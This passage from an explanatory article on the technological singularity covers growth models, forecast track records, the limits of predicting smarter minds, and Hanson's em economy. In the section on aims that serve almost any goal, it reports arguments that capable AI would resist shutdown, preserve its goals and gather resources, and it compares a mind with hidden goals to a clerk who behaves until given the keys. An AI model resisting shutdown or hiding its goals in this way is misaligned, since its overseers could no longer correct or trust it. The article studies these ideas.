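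Growth in Roodman's model is almost certain to reach infinity even with randomness included, though he had hoped randomness would make infinity possible but not inevitable. Starting from the output of 2019, the chance that growth never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69. The median date for reaching it is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range covers only the uncertainty about the median within one model and one set of data, and other reasonable choices of data give other medians.

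| Data used | Median date of infinity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, every year since 1950 | 2060 | 9 years |
| From 1 million BCE, about one year per decade since 1950 | 2041 | 7 years |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year since 1950 | 2073 | 14 years |
| From 10,000 BCE, about one year per decade since 1950 | 2047 | 8 years |

Roodman mildly prefers the bottom row. He worries that yearly figures mix short-term ups and downs into the long-term trend, and that growth worked differently before people had language. But the choice between yearly figures and one per decade moves the date by 26 years for the same history. When he applied the same method to population, the median date was 2175, about 150 years after the doomsday date in the 1960 forecast.

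The predicted date has also moved later as more data were included. With data up to 2000, the median was 2031, 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, still 28 years away. One reason is that the model predicts faster growth than the world has had. Roodman's constants imply growth of about 7% a year at the output of 2019, but output grew by only 2.9% that year. If growth started from 3.6%, its average since 2000, and accelerated with the same exponent, output would reach infinity in about 2069.

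Roodman tested the model by repeatedly fitting it to the data before a given date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 were low in the simulated range. If the model were right, its errors would fall on either side at random, but its forecasts were too low for about a century and then too high for three decades, so a forecaster could not have relied on the errors to cancel out.

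The million-year data reveal another weakness in the model. In the fit with yearly figures since 1950, a simulated humanity that starts a million years ago has a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman suggests either that anyone able to ask why humanity took off must live in a history where it did, however unlikely that was, or that the model leaves out something important, which he thinks it surely does.

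Roodman thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the infinity, even though he does not expect infinite output. He concludes that if the long-term pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI. He also takes the infinity as a sign that human development is unstable and could "spike or plunge". In one simulation, he added natural resources, which sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up. Output still accelerated for centuries, then collapsed to zero when the resources ran out.

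A follow-up report from Open Philanthropy concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain".

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

A forecaster can look for early signs of acceleration in today's economy instead of extrapolating thousands of years of output. The Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). In his model, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, produce everything. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, slow-growing labour holds back the economy however good the machines become. If it is above 1, machines do more and more of the work, including making more machines, and growth accelerates without limit. With an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10% a year, growth in the model takes off after about 70 years.

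Nordhaus defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year, so his version involves no infinity. He derived six tests from the model and applied them mostly to American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
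| Capital's share of income is rising | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | Capital fell slowly relative to output | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Up, especially software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Official figures hide fast productivity growth | No broad surge outside information technology | Negative |

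He then extended the two positive trends. In his simulations, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. At the recent pace, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to rise to a comparable level. He also found that consumer spending since 1929 has shifted slightly away from the goods whose prices fall fastest, which slows growth by about 0.1% a year.

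The ambiguous first test matters most because small differences in the elasticity greatly change the date. In a standard model with elasticity σ, the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. For capital's share to rise from 40% to 80%, that ratio must rise sixfold, from 2/3 to 4, so effective capital per worker must grow by a factor of 6^(σ/(σ − 1)). The last column assumes steady growth of 13% a year in effective capital per worker.

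| Elasticity | Growth in effective capital needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 216-fold | 44 years |
| 1.25 | about 7,800-fold | 73 years |
| 1.1 | about 360 million-fold | 161 years |
| 1 | no amount is enough | never |

Nordhaus could not reliably distinguish the American elasticity from 1, and he noted that it may change over time. His estimate therefore cannot settle whether the singularity would never arrive, as an elasticity of 1 implies, or would arrive in 161 years, as 1.1 implies. AI could also raise the elasticity by learning jobs that earlier machines could not do, and data from before modern language models could not be used to predict that.

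*Failed Singularity Model*, an *Overcoming Bias* comment on an earlier version of the study, counts four of the six predictions as rejected. In the 2017 revision, one of those four is only ambiguous. The study appeared in an economics journal as Nordhaus (2021). *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about that version, puts the singularity no earlier than 2100.

Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now track the same six signs over time. Their *Tracking the economic singularity* sets rules for deciding how strongly each sign points to a takeoff. They expect interest rates to rise along with growth if a takeoff comes. They caution that the signs are consistent with explosive growth driven by AI but don't prove that it is coming.

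Economists disagree about whether the productivity test has begun to turn positive. In Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that output in American information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and concluded that AI was already contributing a lot to productivity. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* is more sceptical. It reports that workers used generative AI in only 5.7% of working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. If AI made each of those hours 30% more productive, it would have raised the output of the whole economy by about 1.7% in total, which is far from growth of 20% a year.

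Like Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, these signs could appear late if AI first speeds up only the research inside a few companies.

### The record of recent AI forecasts

Forecasts about AI itself have been easier to check, because researchers test new systems every few months. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In early 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, though most qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, events the scenario placed in December 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029.

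That calculation assumes the shortfall stays constant. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI research, so slower progress at the start also delays the later acceleration. But if this feedback turned out stronger than the scenario assumes, it could make up the lost time. The grading covers only the months before the feedback was expected to matter much.

Other forecasters have been too cautious about AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. It checked the early results in 2025. On four tests of AI, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of about 9%, and experts had given them about 25%. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030.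 AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, the median date for the first general AI system was about 2040 in late 2022. It moved to the early 2030s during 2023 and was still there in 2026. Neither forecast can be checked yet, because the event has not happened. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something important, but if a few months of news can move the median by most of a decade, it was not a precise estimate.

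A record of one to three years can show whether forecasters tend to expect too much or too little, and whether events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. It is much less useful for identifying which growth curve the world is on. The table shows three curves that start at 1 and initially grow at 3.3% a year. The hyperbola reaches infinity after 30 years, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

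| Time from now | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.104 | 1.105 | 1.111 |
| 29 years | 2.5 | 2.6 | 30 |
| 100 years | 8.2 | 28 | no value |

After three years, the highest and lowest of the three curves differ by less than 1%. A forecaster who had used any one of them would have an excellent record so far, but at most one of the curves could be right about the far side.

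A three-year forecast is a harder test for AI than for the economy, because at its recent pace the world's stock of AI computing power doubles about five times in three years, while world output grows by only about 9%. Forecasters who were right about AI through five doublings would deserve some trust about the next one or two, as long as the causes of AI's growth stayed the same. A singularity would change those causes as people handed research over to machines, and nobody has yet measured how accurate a forecast was across such a change.

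Asking more questions about the same three years would not supply the missing evidence, because a hundred such questions may amount to only a few independent tests. If AI progresses faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and science can all be wrong at once, much as Roodman's model was too low in 1820, 1870 and 1913.

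## Whether people can predict what smarter minds will do

A perfect forecast of a growth curve would give the size of a future economy or the speed of its computers, but not what anyone would do with them, which depends on the minds in charge. According to the event horizon thesis, the central claim of one of the three schools of thought about the singularity, people cannot foresee what the world will be like once minds smarter than theirs exist.

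### The event horizon thesis

Vinge encountered this problem while writing fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI, quotes him recalling an attempt to write something like a story about the first person with artificially raised intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge decided that anyone who imagines such minds reaches "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". In his 1993 paper, he wrote that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now led them to the unknowable much sooner.

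Vernor Vinge did not think speed alone would put a mind beyond understanding. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman" and thought the deeper change would come from minds of a better kind. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI researchers write, gives the usual argument for the thesis. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, and you are not. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

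1. Anyone who can predict a mind's choices is at least as intelligent as that mind.
2. People will be less intelligent than the minds that come after a singularity.
3. So people cannot predict those minds' choices.
4. Those choices will shape the world.
5. So people cannot foresee that world.

The last step needs a further assumption, that nobody can predict the result of a series of choices without predicting the choices themselves.

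The comparison with a black hole is also less apt than it sounds. No signal can get out from inside an event horizon, but physicists can still calculate what happens there, because their theory breaks down only at the black hole's middle. For example, they can calculate that an astronaut who fell through the horizon of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way would reach its middle in little more than a minute at most.

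### Predicting a chess champion

Chess tests the claim that only an equal can predict a mind's choices. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* considers Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move in every position could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known its moves in advance.

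There are two exceptions. In a very simple game, such as noughts and crosses, ordinary players already know the best moves, so a genius cannot surprise them. Someone with a copy of a program can also find out its moves by running the copy. This would be little help with a superintelligence, because the running copy would itself be a superintelligence.

Predicting the result of a game is much easier than predicting the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. But he can still predict that Kasparov will probably win. Chess ratings make such predictions precise. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher, the formula for that player's expected share of the points is

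1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Kasparov's highest rating was 2851. Against a club player rated 1600, he could expect to score 99.9% of the points. Someone who had never learned the rules of chess could calculate this from the two ratings.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. Arbital calls this "Vingean uncertainty". As an opponent gets stronger, people become less sure of its moves and more sure of the result.

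The article shows why a prediction of a chess game's result does not follow from predictions of its moves. Suppose a club player gives a probability for each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a program called RandomBlue then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. On any single turn, the player gives the same probabilities for both programs' moves, but expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose.

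| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the player gives each next move | the same | the same |
| What a surprising move usually means | The program saw something the player missed | The program made a mistake |
| Likely winner | Deep Blue | The player |

Suppose one in ten of Deep Blue's moves looks like a mistake to the club player but is a deep move. The player can't tell which odd-looking move is the deep one, so he spreads a probability of 10% over all of them. RandomBlue also plays an odd-looking move one turn in ten, but it usually picks a real mistake. It has only a 1.5% chance of playing 40 moves without an odd-looking one.

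In the podcast interview *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, from Conversations with Tyler, Kasparov said that top players no longer compete against machines. "It's useless because you know the outcome," he explained. People know the outcome because they have seen thousands of games. They had less evidence before Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, and Arbital's *Deep Blue* notes that he had won the previous year's match 4–2. Forecasters would have no match record for the first mind smarter than people in every field.

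### When nobody knows the goals

The forecaster knows the goals of both the chess player and the driver. The chance that a mind reaches the result we predicted by pursuing it is the probability that it has the goal we think it has, multiplied by the probability that it succeeds if it does. If the first probability is 80%, this chance is 40% for a mind that succeeds half the time and just under 80% for one that almost never fails. Greater intelligence removes the doubt about ability but none of the doubt about goals. If the mind wants something incompatible with our prediction, greater intelligence makes the prediction less likely to come true.

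People might infer a mind's goals from its past actions. Arbital suggests that if those actions have all had one kind of result, that result may be what the mind wants. But different goals can produce the same behaviour for a long time. For example, a bank clerk who plans to steal from the vault behaves just like an honest one until they are given the keys.

Even people who know a smarter mind's goal may be able to predict little about the outcome. A chess player who hears only that Kasparov won could not reconstruct the final position, because he could have won in an enormous number of positions. Similarly, someone who knew that a superintelligence wanted people to be happy would not know whether those people would live in cities, in space or as computer programs.

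Chess, unlike history, also has a fixed list of possible results. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a beginner cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. A superintelligence acting in the world has no such limit on its options. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* put this in terms of information theory, which measures the surprise of an event of probability p as −log2 p. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits of surprise. If p is zero, the surprise is infinite, and the reader expected a superintelligence to think of things that people had given no probability because they had never thought of them.

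A forecaster can avoid infinite surprise by always reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of". This makes the forecast more honest, but it doesn't help predict what that something might be.

### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a separate argument against foreseeing history in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking the belief, which he found in Marxism among other places, that history follows laws from which scientists can work out its future course. The heart of the argument has three steps:

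1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. People cannot predict by scientific methods how their knowledge will grow.
3. So they cannot predict the course of history.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the second step with someone in the Old Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To say what will be invented, this person has to describe a wheel, and so has already invented it.

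Popper believed he could prove the second step by logic. A predictor that tries to calculate its own future results can finish only when it has produced them, which is too late for a prediction. He applied this argument to scientists, calculating machines and whole societies of predictors.

His argument applies to the year 1500 as much as to 2050, because people in 1500 could not have known what Newton or Darwin would discover. It is therefore not specific to a singularity. His argument and the event horizon thesis also differ on who is unable to make predictions.

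| | Event horizon thesis | Popper's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle to foresight | The forecaster is less intelligent | The forecaster lacks knowledge that nobody has yet |
| Period it covers | After smarter minds exist | All of history in which knowledge grows |
| Would a superintelligence escape it? | Yes, until a smarter one appeared | No, not about its own discoveries |

If Popper is right, minds on the far side could not fully predict their own future either, as long as they kept learning. A singularity could still make prediction harder, because faster discovery would make history unforeseeable fewer years ahead.

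Popper said that his argument rules out predicting only those social developments that depend on new knowledge, so economists can still forecast what will happen under stated conditions. People can also predict that a discovery will happen without knowing its content. A novelist may know that she will finish her book by spring without having worked out the ending, and many people correctly expected computers to beat the world chess champion long before anyone knew how to write the program. Such predictions work best in a narrow field with a clear goal, so they work less well for the future of civilisation, which is broad and has no clear goal.

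### The discussion of 1998

In 1998 Hanson organized a debate on whether Vinge's idea could withstand criticism. According to Hanson's introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people, including I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen wrote comments, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group interested in using technology to transform human life.

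Hanson had already made his sharpest objection that July, in an email to a correspondent who thought that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered that there is "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. He added that events further away are always harder to predict. Someone who believes in an event horizon must also show that, after a particular date, prediction suddenly becomes harder than the passage of time alone would make it.

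In his formal comment, Hanson criticized Vinge's analogy that people are to posthumans as goldfish are to people. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, not because they are too far below people in intelligence. People have a general language and sciences of the mind, so they could learn at least the general nature of many minds more capable than their own. Groups of people also manage large systems that no single person fully understands. Hanson thought the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead people look, as usual, with no point beyond which they can't predict anything.

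Other participants questioned whether even the goldfish are as helpless as Vinge thought. In Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that insects deal with people quite well. Butterflies fly away from people as they do from other large animals, and lice and cockroaches have thrived around humans. Their instincts capture the few facts about people that matter to them. But those instincts didn't help against insecticides, which were unlike anything in the insects' past. If people understood superintelligence only as well as a cockroach understands people, they might predict its everyday behaviour but fail to foresee an action that would destroy them.

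Bostrom thought that unpredictability should not be part of the definition of a singularity. If nobody could know anything about what follows, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. He suggested that the builders of the first superintelligence might pass on their own values to it, in which case forecasters could concentrate on who the builders would be and what they would want. He admitted that a mistake could give the superintelligence other values, and that even the right values would leave hard questions, such as how to arrange a universe so that it contains as much pleasure as possible.

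Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He restated his position in a mild form that he still thought very credible: people may well create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continues for some years, and progress would then become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. His intuition favoured the strong version, but he said Hanson's view had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that a superhuman mind might have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. He also enjoyed speculating about such minds, and thought that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" in a slow takeoff.

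Some participants suggested that the singularity is only a horizon, which moves back as people approach it. Vinge agreed that this would be a fair description for someone whose own intelligence was growing, but he doubted that such a person would remain the same person. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. In one sense the child is an improved embryo, but few people would say that the embryo had moved its horizon.

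Hanson ended the exchange frustrated, with the words "O.K. Uncle". He had hoped for a claim specific enough to test, and complained that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes will come when superhumans arrive. That mild claim is hard to refute, but in making it Vinge gave up the idea of an opaque wall across the future. If the future is merely harder to understand, it makes sense to ask which parts of it people can still understand.

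### Limits set by physical law

The laws of physics are the most obvious thing that would still hold after a singularity. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who also took part in 1998, pointed out that people can rule out some futures without knowing what technology will exist. Einstein's theory of relativity makes it very unlikely that any mind will send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proof used only facts known since the 1920s, so people may be able to discover further limits on future minds without new experiments.

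Mathematics also limits what smarter minds can do. If solving a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a computer 10^30 times as fast could solve problems only about 100 units larger in the same time. Nielsen cited a problem that computer scientists have proved is impractical to solve for this reason, even at modest sizes. Vinge accepted that such examples show some clearly stated goals are unattainable, however clever the mind.

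However, people may be wrong about the laws of physics, or about what those laws imply. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably been shining for less than 100 million years. His physics was sound for the energy sources he knew. But the Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, and it can shine that long because it runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered. Kelvin had allowed for an unknown energy source, and forecasters of the far side would be wise to allow for unknown physics too.

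Physical limits also leave most questions open. We can use the speed of light to work out how fast a civilisation could spread at most, but not whether it will want to. Nielsen himself was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, since forecasts about today's institutions are already poor.

### Competition and scarcity

Hanson has made the most detailed attempt to predict such institutions. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that engineers will learn to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer before anyone builds human-level AI another way. He calls such a copy an "em", short for emulation, and applies standard economics, physics and social science to a world full of them.

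Hanson's central prediction is that wages will fall until they barely pay for an em's computer, energy and cooling. As long as an em can earn more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another copy, and every extra copy pushes wages down. In his scenario, employers copy only the best workers, so most ems descend from a few hundred people. They live in a few dense cities, typically think roughly a thousand times as fast as humans, and double their economy every month or so. Ordinary humans no longer earn wages, but those who own shares or land become rich. Hanson expects this era to last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years, before something else replaces it.

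Hanson can reason about ems without knowing what they think about, just as an economist can predict that a frost in Brazil will raise the price of coffee without knowing any coffee traders. But he avoids much of the original problem because ems are copies of human minds. Their numbers and speed make them weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, but they still want what people want. *The Age of Em* is therefore better evidence that people can forecast an unfamiliar economy than that they can forecast the behavior of a new kind of mind.

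So far AI has also taken a different route. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on large amounts of data, and none is a scan of a brain. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Hanson expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, and for at least 10% without taking those assumptions for granted.

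A more general objection is that the wage prediction assumes real competition. If one government or company controlled all the computers, it could limit copying and pay ems whatever it liked. Bostrom raised this point in 1998. He said economics should predict some behaviour of superintelligent agents if several of them compete, but he suspected there might be only one. An economic forecast of the far side therefore depends on a political forecast of whether power will be divided or locked in.

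### Aims that serve almost any goal

Certain aims might be predictable even for a single mind with unknown goals, because they help with nearly any goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built only to play chess would, if it were capable enough, resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while off. It would also try to get more computing power, because that would help it win more games. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that very intelligent minds could have almost any final goal, but that most would try to survive, keep their goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve their technology and gather resources.

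Arbital adds that this could help people to recognise an intelligence they did not understand. If explorers found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables, they could tell that it moved electrical power efficiently without knowing what the power was for.

A simple calculation supports part of the argument. Suppose one path leads to a single outcome and another leaves a choice among three others. If a mind ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite lies on the second path three times out of four. If the second path leads to 99 outcomes, its favourite lies there 99 times out of 100. Staying alive and owning resources both keep options open, so most randomly chosen goals favour them.

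In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine such cases. He found that minds with randomly chosen desires lean towards options that leave more choices for later, leave less to chance and preserve their present desires. He did not find a bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the effect gives at best weak support for predictions of catastrophe. Training, rather than chance, shapes an AI's goals, and it could make the AI more or less interested in power than a mind with random desires would be.

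The argument also depends on how much a mind wants. A program whose only goal is to finish one calculation by noon has little use for a second data centre, but a mind that wants as much of something as possible can use every resource it can get. In 1998 Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence that wants to turn the matter of the universe into the greatest possible number of park benches. He also predicted that a superintelligence would spread in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light.

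Astronomers can partly test this prediction, because other civilisations may have developed superintelligence before us. They have seen no sign of a civilisation that has rebuilt its galaxy. That could mean such civilisations are extremely rare, that they are too far away for their light to have reached us, or that superintelligent minds do not expand as Bostrom expects. Vinge once suggested that they are too strange for us to interact with.

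If Bostrom is right, people can predict the early behaviour of an ambitious superintelligence better than its later behaviour. A mind that wants park benches and one that wants works of art would both begin by collecting matter and energy. Their behaviour would differ once they started using these resources, and the far side is what they do from then on.

### A world of trial and error

These arguments assume that a sufficiently intelligent mind can get what it wants. *The Anti-Singularity* (2026), a post on LessWrong, describes a world in which intelligence achieves less because most things have no simple explanation and can be understood only through trial and error. The post says "I don't know" about how likely such a world is, and considers a good singularity more probable.

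Biology is one of the post's two models. Living things result from billions of years of unplanned tinkering, so what researchers learn about one disease often doesn't apply to the next, and drugs still fail in trials after companies have spent a billion dollars on them. The other model comes from the mathematician Stephen Wolfram, who studied rows of black and white cells in which simple rules produce each new row from the last. Under one rule, Rule 30, the pattern becomes so irregular that finding a distant row generally requires working out all the rows before it. Wolfram calls this "computational irreducibility". Yudkowsky compares this with a coin that someone turns over once a minute, where anyone can say at once which side will be up after a hundred minutes.

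In an irreducible world, a superintelligence could not foresee the future either. According to the post, AI would still be powerful because it could try millions of possibilities while a person tries one. There would be many specialised systems, each suited to its own surroundings, rather than one mind that solves every problem. People would tend these systems like gardeners. This world would never settle down, because new problems would keep arriving.

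Commenters on the post asked why people would remain the gardeners. If the best method is to build and test many narrow systems, an AI could do that too. One commenter concluded that the anti-singularity "just gets us to the same place slower". The author replied that an AI bureaucracy would be as confused and error-prone as a human one, and that simpler systems trading information through markets would do better. The author thus argued against a single ruling mind but did not address the worry that AI could replace the gardeners.

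Some results can be predicted even when a mind has to work by trial and error. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* compared Kasparov and the airport driver to a thermostat. Anyone can predict that it will keep a room near 20°C without knowing when it will switch the heating on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat doesn't need a weather forecast because it keeps measuring the temperature and correcting it. A mind that could correct its mistakes quickly might reach its goals just as reliably in a world it could not predict. It would have far fewer chances to correct them if each trial took years, as with a new drug.

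In 1998, Vinge considered a similar world, in which software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power and large systems keep collapsing under their own complexity. If programmers went on engineering their systems step by step, he would bet on stagnation. If they turned to methods more like biology, whose results are harder to predict, he thought the singularity was probably on its way, and that within ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in terms borrowed from animals. Today's leading AI systems do come from training rather than step-by-step design, though they took longer to arrive than he suggested. Vinge saw such methods as a way past the limits of human engineering, while *The Anti-Singularity* treats them as a hint that there may be no general theory of intelligence to find. One way to test these views is to see whether a system that improves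 by trial and error in one field also gets better in fields where it has had no practice.
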